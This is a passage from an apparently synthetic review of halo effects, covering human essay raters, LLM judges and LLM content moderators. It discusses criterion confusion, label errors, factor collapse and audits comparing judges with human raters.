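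The raters scored 2,000 student responses to a seventh-grade writing task. Each of four groups of 40 raters scored one trait: development, organization, voice or conventions (the mechanics of writing). A fifth group of 40 scored all four traits. Two raters from each group scored every essay, and the researchers added the two raters' scores together. In the single-trait groups, a rater's score for one trait could not influence their score for another, because they scored only one.

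| Traits | Correlation, different raters | Correlation, same raters |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Organization and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Organization and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Having the same raters score all the traits raised every correlation, by between 0.12 and 0.17. An increase this uniform is what one would expect if a general impression affects all traits about equally, as Solomonson and Lance concluded. But most of the correlation was present even when different raters scored the traits, so joint scoring can't have caused most of it. After correcting for measurement error, Lai and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.99 between voice and organization in the single-trait scores, so those two traits may have been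 almost the same thing.

The same data allow a test of discriminant validity, which is the extent to which scores for different traits really measure different things. The usual rule is that two measurements of the same trait should agree more closely than measurements of two different traits. For a moderator with two ways of scoring, A and B, this would mean:

r(hate by A, hate by B) > r(hate by A, violence by A)

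The raters who scored all four traits failed this test on some pairs of traits. Their organization scores correlated 0.65 with the single-trait group's organization scores, but 0.73 with their own development scores. Moderators can use a simpler check, which is to take pairs of posts that violate different policies and count how often the classifier tells them apart.

Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to groups at random, and 85% of the raters who scored only development were under 60, compared with 40% of those who scored everything. However, all the groups followed the same training procedure and had similar rates of agreement.

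Lai and colleagues fitted a model that separated each trait from whatever the scores from one procedure had in common. Even the single-trait scores had a common component, and it correlated 0.91 with the common component of the joint scores. The researchers found this odd, but shared reactions to an essay, mentioned earlier, could explain it.

### Changing the prompt

This experiment is much easier to run with an LLM than with human raters. The same model can score the same posts twice, once with all the policies in one prompt and once with a separate prompt for each policy. Researchers don't need to match groups of raters, and earlier answers don't carry over if each call starts afresh.

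Suppose researchers do this with the 1,000 harmless posts. Each category wrongly flags 100 posts under both procedures, but separate scoring produces about 32 double flags and joint scoring produces 60. Phi is about 0.25 with separate scoring and 0.56 with joint scoring. Because the posts are the same in both cases, the extra 28 or so double flags must come from the change in the prompt, apart from random variation.

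A phi of 0.56 from the joint prompt alone could not have established this, so experiments that change the prompt are better than correlations for identifying halo from joint scoring. According to Saal and colleagues, Nisbett and Wilson made a similar point about people, arguing that only an experiment could demonstrate the strong form of halo.

The two prompts would need to describe each policy in the same words, since a difference in wording could otherwise cause the result. Researchers would also need to shuffle the order of the policies in the joint prompt and, if the model's answers vary, repeat the calls. If joint scoring changed the number of false positives, raw counts of double flags would not be comparable, and phi or the ratio of observed to expected double flags would be more informative.

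The cause of the remaining phi of 0.25 would still be unclear. The model might make separate mistakes about harmful-looking posts, or it might form the same general impression of a post whichever policy it is asked about. Separate prompts would produce correlated errors in either case.

### When the reference labels are wrong

These calculations on harmless posts depend on knowing which posts are harmless. Many benchmarks record only one harm per item, so a classifier that correctly finds a second harm appears to have made a mistake. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, studied this problem by relabelling existing sets of toxic prompts and model responses. Ten annotators marked which of 15 categories applied to each item, and the researchers kept the labels chosen by a majority.

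The 15,063 items have 24,034 labels, or about 1.6 each. If only one label were recorded per item, about 9,000 labels would be missing, and a perfect classifier would appear to have made about 9,000 false positives. These apparent errors would also look correlated, because an item with four real harms and one recorded label would seem to have three wrong flags at once.

Missing labels could distort the earlier example in the same way. Suppose 30 of the 60 double-flagged posts actually violated both policies and the annotators missed this. Without those posts, 970 harmless posts would remain, with 70 wrong flags for each category and 30 double flags. Phi would fall from 0.56 to 0.38.

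Asking annotators for every applicable label creates the opposite risk, because human labels may contain halo too. In one example, Kou and colleagues label a user who hates a neighbour and wants to harm him without getting caught as hateful or violent content, physical harm, and fraudulent or deceptive activity. The last label is debatable, since wanting to escape punishment is not obviously fraud. The annotators also judged all 15 categories together, the arrangement that raised the correlations in the essay study. A majority vote would not remove a mistake that most annotators made.

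If the reference labels contain halo, a classifier with the same halo looks accurate, while one that distinguishes the harms better appears to miss some. Eckes and Jin discuss Balzer and Sulsky's suggestion of using expert ratings as the standard, but point out that experts may show halo too. A platform could reduce the problem by giving each policy to a different group of annotators, at least for a sample of posts, and by hiding the classifier's flags from them.

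## Do LLM moderators confuse one harm criterion with another?

LLM moderators seem to confuse some criteria, but few studies have tested this directly. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave models the same text under three criteria and checked whether the answer changed when it should.

Under the wording criterion, a text is unsafe if offensive or other sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. Under the intent criterion, it is unsafe if its author expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour. Under the instructions criterion, it is unsafe if it contains practical guidance or details that someone could copy. These criteria are aspects of harm rather than categories such as hate and self-harm, so the study is only indirect evidence about confusion between categories.

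The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The texts came from four datasets: online comments (Civil Comments), sensitive social media posts (X-Sensitive), OpenAI's moderation dataset, and conversations between users and chatbots (ToxicChat). The models judged each criterion in a separate call.

### Measuring pairs of answers

Every text has a reference label, meaning the answer that counts as correct, for each criterion. For any two criteria, Zhang and colleagues divided the texts into those with the same reference label on both and those with different labels. They then calculated two measures:

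same-label pair accuracy = same-label texts with both answers right / all same-label texts

different-label pair accuracy = different-label texts with both answers right / all different-label texts

A model that always gave both criteria the same verdict would score 0% on the different-label measure, even though one of its two answers would be right every time. A model that flipped a coin for each answer would score about 25% on both measures.

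The models did fairly well when the researchers merged each dataset's original labels into "safe" and "unsafe". Accuracy ranged from 90% to 94% on ToxicChat and from 64% to 77% on Civil Comments, the hardest dataset. Recall was at least 75% for every model on every dataset.

On the separate wording criterion, the models produced many more false positives than misses on both Civil Comments and ToxicChat. For example, at least one model flagged "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day", although the criterion allows mild, incidental swearing. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes similar errors in another moderation model, which reacted to individual words and sometimes treated mentioning a sensitive subject as endorsing harm.

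The models had the most trouble distinguishing intent from instructions. In each cell of this table, the first figure is the same-label accuracy for those two criteria and the second is the different-label accuracy.

| Dataset | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 99% / 25% | 99% / 29% | 99% / 28% | 74% / 31% |
| X-Sensitive | 98% / 34% | 98% / 39% | 94% / 22% | 65% / 29% |
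| OpenAI dataset | 91% / 47% | 85% / 53% | 83% / 38% | 71% / 24% |
| ToxicChat | 24% / 7% | 59% / 17% | 43% / 6% | 56% / 15% |

The 99% figures are less impressive than they look, because few texts in Civil Comments contain instructions and answering "safe" on both criteria is usually right. On ToxicChat, all four models did worse than chance on texts whose two labels differ, so their mistakes there were systematic.

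However, a high different-label score doesn't prove that a model can tell two criteria apart. For wording and intent on Civil Comments, Gemini was right on 72% of different-label texts but only 39% of same-label texts. Over-flagging on wording would produce this pattern, because a model that often answers "unsafe" for wording and "safe" for intent is right about a rude but well-meant comment and wrong about a harmless one.

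### A question with no instructions in it

One ToxicChat message reads, "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" Its reference label is unsafe for intent, because the author seems to want to kill someone, but safe for instructions, because the message contains no method. Llama labeled it unsafe on both criteria.

Under the instructions policy in Llama's prompt, a text that only requests guidance is safe. The error therefore resembles the strong form of halo, in which a general opinion overrides clear evidence about one trait. A platform might still want to block the message, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but an instructions flag would send it to the wrong specialists.

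In another example, a user who wants to avoid piracy websites asks which ones to avoid most. Both reference labels are safe. Llama judged the intent safe but flagged the message for instructions, so the error can't come from applying one verdict to both labels. The word "piracy" alone may have triggered the flag.

### How reliable are the reference labels?

The datasets had no separate labels for the three criteria, so the researchers used another model, GPT-4.1, to help create them. It scored each text from 0 to 10 for sensitive wording (w), harmful themes (h), the author's support for what the text describes (s), steps or methods (m), vivid detail (v) and the author's distance from the subject (d). It did not see the three criteria. Fixed rules then turned the scores into labels:

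- Wording is unsafe if w > 2.
- Intent is unsafe if h > 3, s > 3 and s − d > 2.
- Instructions are unsafe if h > 3 and either m > 4 or v > 4.

Suppose the killing question scored 9 for harmful themes, 6 for support and 0 for distance, steps and vivid detail. It would be labelled unsafe for intent and safe for instructions. But a vivid account of a murder could count as instructions under the rule for that label, even if it gave no usable method. A model that called such an account safe would be wrong by the reference label but arguably right by the policy.

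The choice of thresholds doesn't seem to explain the main result. With stricter thresholds, different-label accuracy for intent and instructions on ToxicChat was 11% for Gemini, 13% for GPT-5.2, 4% for Llama and 14% for Qwen.

Errors in the reference labels are a more serious concern, because they tend to be concentrated among the texts whose two reference labels differ. Suppose the correct labels for intent and instructions differ on 50 of 1,000 texts, and the reference label for intent is wrong 10% of the time. Then 95 of the 950 texts whose labels should match would appear to have different labels, as would 45 of the 50 whose labels do differ. A perfect moderator would agree with the reference labels on only 45 of these 140 texts, or 32%.

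Zhang and colleagues checked for label errors by asking five people with research backgrounds in language processing to label 200 texts. The sample deliberately included many texts whose labels for intent and instructions differed. The majority agreed with the reference labels on 82% of texts for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions. If errors on intent and instructions were independent, both labels would be right for about 82% of texts, which is far too often for label errors alone to explain scores of 6% to 17%.

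That comparison makes the labels look somewhat better than they are. The agreement figures combine all four datasets and leave out texts where most people were uncertain or there was no clear majority. Individual annotators agreed with one another on intent only 71% of the time.

The human check also doesn't show that people would do better than the models at the same task. The models received a policy of two or three sentences, while the annotators had detailed guidelines with examples. One of those examples was the killing question itself, with the correct answer for instructions.

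### Other ways to fail a pair

A model can get a pair of answers wrong without over-flagging. When the correct answers are unsafe for intent and safe for instructions, a model can fail by flagging both, flagging neither or flagging only the instructions. Different-label accuracy counts all three failures equally, but only the first adds a false positive to a correctly flagged harm.

Gemini probably often flagged neither criterion, since it missed most of the texts labelled unsafe in ToxicChat, with a recall of only 16% for intent and 29% for instructions. Its different-label score of 7% may reflect missed harm more than over-flagging. Over-flagging is a more plausible explanation for GPT-5.2, Llama and Qwen, which made more false positives than misses on both criteria in that dataset. But a model that over-flags in general, as some in *Safety-Flag* do, would also flag both criteria without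 confusing them.

Gemini was right on both intent and instructions for only 24% of the ToxicChat texts where the two criteria have the same correct label. A model that gave both criteria the same answer could have been right on all of these texts, so the low accuracy is also a sign of ordinary error.

Some of the published ToxicChat figures are also inconsistent with each other. Gemini was right on wording for 82% of messages and on instructions for 63%, so it must have been right on both for at least 45%. But it was right on both for only 16% of messages where the two criteria had the same label, and for 50% where the labels differed. These figures are compatible only if at most 15% of messages have the same label on both criteria. The same calculation for Qwen shows that at least 41% must, yet the reference labels were the same for every model.

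Some of these figures must be wrong or come from different sets of messages, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the general pattern. All four models had trouble separating intent from instructions on all four datasets.

### What separate calls rule out

Each call contained only one criterion, so a shared prompt can't have caused the confusion. When Llama judged the killing question under the instructions policy, the prompt didn't include the intent policy or Llama's earlier answer about intent. The error must have come from how Llama handled the question under the instructions policy.

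Llama may have treated the message as dangerous overall, or it may have failed to apply the distinction between asking for instructions and giving them. The word "kill" may also have misled it on the instructions criterion without affecting how it treated the message overall. Similarly, Lai and colleagues found that human essay raters' scores had a strong common component even when each rater scored only one trait.

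The study never had a model judge all three criteria together, so it can't show whether joint scoring would have made the confusion worse.

A related spillover, though not between harm categories, occurs when a moderator's judgment of the user's prompt influences its judgment of the chatbot's response. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, compared judgments of responses with and without the prompt in view. Seeing a harmful prompt led moderators to flag the response because of what the user had asked, without properly assessing the response itself.

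### Hate speech questions in a single call

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) provide evidence that models don't simply raise every harm score together. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ten questions about each social media comment in a single call. The questions ranged from whether the comment was respectful to whether it called for mass killing, and ended with whether it was hate speech.

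All nine models rated comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater. Given how strict each model was across all questions, all nine were more willing than expected to apply the overall "hate speech" label, but they were generally less willing than expected to say that a comment dehumanized people, called for violence or called for genocide.

About 88% of both people and models labeled one comment about violent actions against disabled people as violent, but 75% of the people also labeled it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models. If the comment didn't call for mass killing, the people showed a stronger halo effect than the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models apply the severe questions more literally, but apply the "hate speech" label to almost any negative language near the name of a targeted group.

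Reversing the order of the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment near the end, also made most models less likely to give hateful ratings. The change was statistically significant for four of them. The odds that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would choose the next more hateful answer fell by almost half. The reversed prompt also left out an example from the question on dehumanization, but that seems unlikely to explain a shift across the whole set of questions.

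This suggests that answers in a joint prompt can depend on what surrounds them. Sachdeva and Boudol measured each model's overall tendency to give hateful ratings, so their result doesn't show that errors cluster on the same comments. They also found that more capable models tended to flag less readily, so results from older models may not apply to newer ones.

### Texts with several real harms

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 1,400 texts. Each model received 12 policies in one prompt and listed the violations. Of the texts, 980 were unsafe, and 81% of those had at least two correct labels.

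Dong and colleagues concluded that models tend to find common harms and miss rarer ones. Their evidence includes the gap between models' micro-F1 and macro-F1 scores, which both combine precision and recall. Micro-F1 pools all the labels, so common ones such as insults count most, while macro-F1 gives each of the 12 labels equal weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro-F1 but only 0.54 on macro-F1.

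False positives can also lower macro-F1. Drug abuse was a correct label for only 34 texts, so a model that found all 34 but wrongly added the label to 34 others would have an F1 score of 0.67 for that category. The models did miss some harms, though. On average, DeepSeek-v3.1 found 86% of the correct labels on each unsafe text, and Claude Sonnet 4 found 81%. A possible reason, according to *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025), is that models generate labels one at a time, as if making a series of single-label choices.

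The results are also weak evidence of over-labelling. The unsafe texts had 1,904 correct labels. If DeepSeek found about 86% of them, its micro-F1 of 0.83 implies that it also assigned a little over 400 wrong labels. It gave no label to 97% of the safe texts, so nearly all the wrong labels must have been on texts that contained a real harm. This estimate is rough because the 86% is an average across texts, not recall over all the labels.

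One would expect this if one real harm made a model more likely to add labels for others, but also if harmful texts were harder to label or the reference labels were incomplete. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an antisemitic joke with crude sexual language five labels, only one of which was among the two reference labels. "Sexual content" counted as a mistake, even though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also chose it and it seems a fair description.

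Labels co-occur less naturally in Dong and colleagues' benchmark because of how it was built. An LLM created some of the examples by combining short texts. Three other LLMs proposed the labels, and people decided the cases where all three disagreed. DeepSeek-v3.1 was one of those three, so its results may overstate its performance.

A second part of the benchmark tested whether models can ignore harms that the rules allow. The rules for an imagined esports chat allowed general insults but forbade gender-based insults and certain kinds of hate and discrimination. GPT-4.1's precision was 51%, so about half of the texts it flagged broke none of the rules. Its precision was 72% under the rules for shopping reviews, which forbade general insults.

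Dong and colleagues suggest that offensive language can override the rules. That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because precision tends to be higher when violations are more common. Insults were the most common violation in the data, so more texts broke the shopping rules.

### Joint false positives

No published study seems to report how often a moderator's false positives for hate, violence and self-harm occur on the same post. One of the closest results, described earlier, is that an older version of GPT-4 often marked hate speech as harassment too. But that result covers only two closely related categories, and the posts did contain hate speech.

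Researchers often have data that could show whether moderators confuse one harm criterion with another, but they report it in ways that hide this. *Poly-Guard* (2025) lists false-positive rates separately for each risk category. Bachar and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation dataset, in which a text can have several labels, but treated each text-label pair as a separate test case.

Zhang, Zhang and Mi, whose detectors for toxicity, spam and negative sentiment were described earlier, reported a Hamming loss of 0.090 in their multi-label test. This means 9% of label decisions were wrong, but Hamming loss does not measure whether the errors fell on the same posts.

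*ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used something close to exact-match accuracy to score models that name harm categories. This measure doesn't show whether a wrong answer had extra labels or missing ones.

Some datasets can't be used to test whether LLM moderators confuse one harm criterion with another. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, each of the 1,500 videos was a test case for only one of three risk categories, so no video could have errors in more than one category.

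Data cleaning can also remove the cases most useful for studying this confusion. *ExpGuard* (2026) used three LLMs to label the data for a moderation model and discarded texts that all three called unsafe but assigned to different harm categories. This filter removed 4.8% of the generated texts in specialized domains, probably including many on which a moderator would be most likely to confuse categories.

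## Do LLM judges show halo when they score several criteria?

LLM judges show halo when they score summaries, essays and chatbot answers, but it is unclear whether they show more of it than trained human raters. Researchers have studied halo more closely in quality scores than in harm categories, partly because several public datasets contain human scores for each quality. The evidence below therefore comes from quality scoring, and only part of it applies to moderation.

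### Early results on news summaries

Much of the early evidence comes from SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Human experts rated each summary for coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (whether the summary covers the important content). A coherent summary can still get the facts wrong.

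Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-4 for four scores in one answer. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores.

Halo probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and correlations tend to be low when one of the scores hardly varies. Stureborg and colleagues also accept that part of GPT-4's correlation is valid. Still, with a correlation of 0.979, GPT-4 could hardly ever have scored a summary high for organization and low for factual accuracy.

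They attributed the excess to anchoring, in which an early score influences later ones. To test this, they had GPT-3.5 score coherence first, second, third or fourth. Its agreement with the experts on coherence, measured by Kendall's tau (a rank correlation), was 0.400, 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 respectively. Agreement fell modestly overall, but was slightly higher in fourth place than in third. Lower agreement also doesn't show that the later scores moved towards the earlier ones.

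A claim that LLM scores are more correlated than human ones also needs to specify which humans, because groups of human raters can differ. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge with two groups who had rated the same SummEval summaries. The judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. The experts' scores predicted the crowd workers' scores no better than the judge's did.

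### Damaging one quality at a time

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 short texts, including summaries and paraphrases. Each kind of edit was meant to damage one quality. Models then scored the original and edited versions on 11 criteria. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each edit should affect.

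One original text summarizes a conversation in which Brian tells Josh that other tablet brands are better than Apple. In one edited version, Brian calls Apple the best brand and warns Josh against Samsung. The new sentences are false but fluent, so the fluency score should stay the same.

The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell after four of the edits.

| Edit | Targeted quality | Fluency | Coherence | Simplicity |
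|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict the source | 3.68 (non-contradiction) | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.54 |
| Misspell words | 3.65 (grammar) | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Add unsupported details | 2.17 (non-hallucination) | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| Delete a sentence | 0.11 (informativeness) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

When a text contradicted its source, its fluency score fell about three-quarters as much as its non-contradiction score. Misspellings had a more limited effect. They should lower fluency, which includes grammar, but they also lowered coherence and simplicity by more than a point.

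The halo effect was stronger for some flaws than for others. Unsupported details hardly changed the scores for fluency or coherence. They did lower the simplicity score, but that may be fair because extra details make a text more complicated. Contradictions, unlike unsupported details, seem to have affected GPT-3.5's whole evaluation.

The model scored each criterion in a separate prompt, so anchoring on an earlier score can't explain these results. Zhang, Peng and Loftin's moderation study, which also used separate calls, found similar confusion between harmful intent and harmful instructions. Hu and colleagues also told the models to rely only on the stated criterion, but the improvements were slight and unstable. The pattern persisted even when they left the criterion blank, which suggests that the models apply a default standard of quality that the written criterion only partly replaces.

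GPT-4, tested on a fifth of the data, was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall but, surprisingly, worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Both models are old, so these results are better evidence that the problem can occur than of how large it is today.

Stable scores on unrelated criteria are evidence against halo only if the judge also lowers the score for the criterion that the edit damaged. In the last row of the table, deleting a sentence didn't lower unrelated scores, but it hardly lowered informativeness either, so the model may not have detected the deletion. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found a similar problem when seven more recent judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't affect them, but changed after only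 31.9% of the edits that should.

### Texts that are good in one way and bad in another

Halo should distort scores most on texts of uneven quality, such as a story with a muddled plot and excellent prose. Li and Chaturvedi (2026) used this idea to measure halo without editing the texts in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*. They tested ten LLMs on news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of reviews, mostly having them score one quality at a time.

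Li and Chaturvedi use a measure called CorrGap, which should be close to zero if a judge scoring coherence ignores a story's other qualities. They took the stories that human raters gave the same coherence score and split them in half by how far each story's coherence ranking was from its average ranking on the other qualities. They did this for every coherence score, then pooled the closer halves into one set and the farther halves into another, so both sets had similar coherence scores. In each set, they calculated the correlation between the judge's coherence scores and the human ones. CorrGap is the difference between the two correlations.

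Every judge had a statistically significant gap on at least some qualities. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, which had the best combination of accuracy and low CorrGap, had significant gaps in 13 of 18 tests, with an average gap of 0.150. Whenever a gap was significant, the judge agreed less with people on the uneven texts. Larger models were generally more accurate but did not necessarily have smaller gaps.

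Mistakes in the human scores could also produce a gap. If a rater accidentally gives a good story a low coherence score, the story looks uneven, and an accurate judge will disagree with the rater. Two checks count against this explanation. Human raters agreed with one another about equally well on even and uneven texts. FactScore also showed no significant gap. This method splits a summary into small factual claims and checks each one against the article, so style has little opportunity to affect its scores.

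The agreement between raters is weaker evidence that the human scores were free of halo, because raters who formed the same general impression of a text would also agree. Li and Chaturvedi interpret the agreement as evidence against halo because they assume that halo would affect raters to different degrees and make them disagree.

### Factor collapse

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from users of a chatbot-comparison site. The judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's. In their version, the judge rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict, all in one response. Averaged across four judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

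Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse. Factor analysis is a method for finding a smaller number of underlying quantities, or factors, that could account for a set of scores. A rubric with five criteria is supposed to measure five different things. If one factor accounts for nearly all the variation in the scores, the factors have collapsed, and the five scores contain little more information than one would.

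Factor collapse isn't necessarily halo, because the answers may really have been good or bad in every way at once. The models in this comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to GPT-4. An answer from OPT-125M is likely to be wrong, incomplete and badly written. Suppose each model's true score on a criterion is its general ability plus something specific to that criterion. If these parts are independent, then the true correlation between two criteria is:

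variance of general ability / (variance of general ability + variance of the specific part)

If general ability has 15 times the variance of the part specific to each criterion, a perfect judge's scores on two criteria would correlate at 15/16, or 0.94. In a group of similar models, general ability might have only twice the variance of the specific part, and the correlation would be 0.67. The same judge could therefore seem to have severe factor collapse with one set of models and much less with another.

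The rubric itself also linked correctness and conciseness by stating that short answers typically score higher on both. A judge that followed this hint would have given correlated scores despite the instruction not to mix criteria.

A single general impression doesn't explain all of the results either. If it determined every score, the five criterion scores should closely predict the overall verdict. They explained about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% to 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without written reasoning. The researchers couldn't extract a usable score from about one in seven of DeepSeek's answers, which may have weakened the link.

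Feuer and colleagues also compared judges using Cronbach's alpha. Zhu objects that clustered errors can raise alpha, just as they raised KR-20 in the earlier example.

### When halo looks like accuracy

Human scores for different qualities can be nearly as correlated as those on Arena-Hard Auto. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) combined the scores that the 12 most consistent raters gave to 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. The overall score correlated 0.993 with the score for complexity of language, 0.982 with logic and 0.976 with willingness to communicate. Some of this correlation may itself be a halo effect, because the raters gave the overall score first.

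With correlations this high, a judge can seem accurate on every quality by giving its general impression each time. When Bannò and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to score complexity, its scores correlated 0.848 with human complexity scores. Its overall scores correlated more strongly with those same human scores, at 0.927. The difference was much larger for willingness to communicate, where the correlation with human scores was 0.340 for GPT-4.1's scores on that quality and 0.910 for its overall scores.

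A judge with complete halo could therefore do better on the usual measure of accuracy than one that gave the qualities different scores. Bannò and colleagues instead tested whether a judge could identify which qualities were unusually weak or strong for a particular essay. Complete halo would not help on this test, because the judge would give every quality of an essay the same score.

GPT-4.1 scored 33.7 for finding weaknesses and 32.0 for finding strengths on a measure that combines precision and recall, with more weight on precision. A single human rater scored 31.4 and 34.6, and random guessing would score about 12. GPT-4.1's ratings therefore contained some information about each quality beyond a general impression, roughly as much as one person's did. The average of two human raters beat all three LLMs in the study.

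### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

In an audit dated August 2026, Sunkavalli measured halo in 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. It used 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP dataset.

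Each judge scored each Portuguese essay three times, each time rating all five of the exam's competencies from 0 to 200 in a single response. A short output limit kept the judge from explaining its reasoning before scoring. Sunkavalli then fitted a Rasch model like the one described earlier and measured halo as the average residual correlation across the ten pairs of competencies.

Average residual halo across the judges was 0.264, but individual judges differed considerably.

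| Judge | Residual halo | Correlation with human total |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Nova Pro | 0.38 | 0.51 |
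| Qwen3 32B | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Agreement with human scores was a poor guide to halo. Nova 2 Lite had more than three times the halo of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their correlations with the human totals were almost the same. Newer versions didn't consistently show less halo. Halo was much lower in Llama 4 Maverick than in Llama 3.3, but about twice as high in Nova 2 Lite as in Nova Lite.

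The raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, much higher than the residual ones. Most of that is probably because good writers tend to do well on several competencies. In a later test, separate calls roughly halved residual halo in the cheaper judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites halo as a reason for using one criterion per call as its main method.

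### Do judges show more halo than people?

The Portuguese essay dataset can't be used to answer this question because it doesn't identify the human raters. The human scores had a residual halo of 0.48, but different people may have scored different essays. If some raters were more lenient than others, their scores would be higher on all five criteria, which would produce residual correlation even if no rater showed halo.

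Sunkavalli's pre-registered comparison therefore used human scores for two sets of English essays, sets 7 and 8, which two trained raters had scored trait by trait. Residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 for the set 7 raters and 0.26 for the set 8 raters, and the pooled human figure was 0.148. The LLM judges averaged 0.264. The difference of 0.116 was just above the required margin of 0.10.

This suggested that LLM judges had at least as much halo as people, but the comparison was weak. The judges and humans had scored different essays, in different languages and on different traits. The pooled figure was also an average of two very different results. The judges showed almost exactly as much halo as the raters of set 8 alone.

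Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score sets 7 and 8 on the same traits as the human raters, and put people and LLMs into one Rasch model for each set. (The provider had withdrawn access to Claude Sonnet 4 by then.) This reversed the result:

| | Set 7 | Set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges, range | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.58 |
| LLM judges, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Human rater with less halo | 0.36 | 0.53 |
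| Human rater with more halo | 0.47 | 0.59 |

On set 7, no judge showed more halo than either of the two human raters. On set 8, only Nova Pro and Qwen3 32B showed more halo than the less halo-prone rater, and no judge showed more than the other.

Sunkavalli nevertheless calls the question unresolved and doesn't claim that people show more halo than LLMs. One reason is that, as mentioned earlier, the human raters' residual halo jumped once the model also included LLMs.

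This may be because 11 of the joint model's 13 raters were LLMs, so their scores would have dominated its estimate of each essay's quality. Suppose the LLMs all rate an essay as mediocre and a human rates it as excellent. The human's scores will be higher than the model predicts on every trait, which looks like halo even if the human is right. The LLMs' shared rating would not show in their residuals. The second comparison may therefore have been biased in the LLMs' favour.

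The second comparison also wasn't pre-registered. Sunkavalli ran it after a reviewer pointed out that the first used different essays and traits, and acknowledges that a clear negative result might not have prompted the same check. The audit is therefore good evidence that LLM judges differ in how much halo they show, but not convincing evidence that they show more than trained people do. Sunkavalli wants a pre-registered study in which people and LLMs score the same essays on the same traits.

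### From quality scores to harm labels

Quality criteria are scored on a scale, and usually all of them apply. Even a badly organized essay has some level of organization. Most harm labels don't apply to most texts, so the size of the halo in essay scores is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will raise.

A halo effect on scores changes a label only when it pushes a score across the threshold. Suppose a moderator scores each harm from 0 to 100 and flags anything above 50, and an unpleasant tone adds 20 points to every score. A post that would otherwise score 35 for hate and 40 for violence gets two wrong flags, while one that would score 5 and 10 gets none, even though the halo is equally strong for both.

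Residual correlations can also depend on very few posts when labels are rare. If a model predicts a 2% chance of a hate flag on a post, the standardized residual is 7.0 when the classifier flags the post and −0.14 when it doesn't. A few posts with two unexpected flags could therefore determine most of the correlation between two labels. Correlations between essay scores draw on many more texts, so a residual correlation of 0.264 between competencies would not be comparable to the same figure between harm labels.

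Halo may also reduce accuracy more in moderation than in essay scoring. An essay that is good overall is usually good on each criterion, which is why GPT-4.1's overall score predicted the separate human scores so well. Knowing that a post is harmful is much less help in predicting which harms it contains. In the benchmark of posts about US elections described earlier, about 63% of the posts with any harm label had only one. These posts resemble the uneven texts on which Li and Chaturvedi's judges did worst, since only one category applies.

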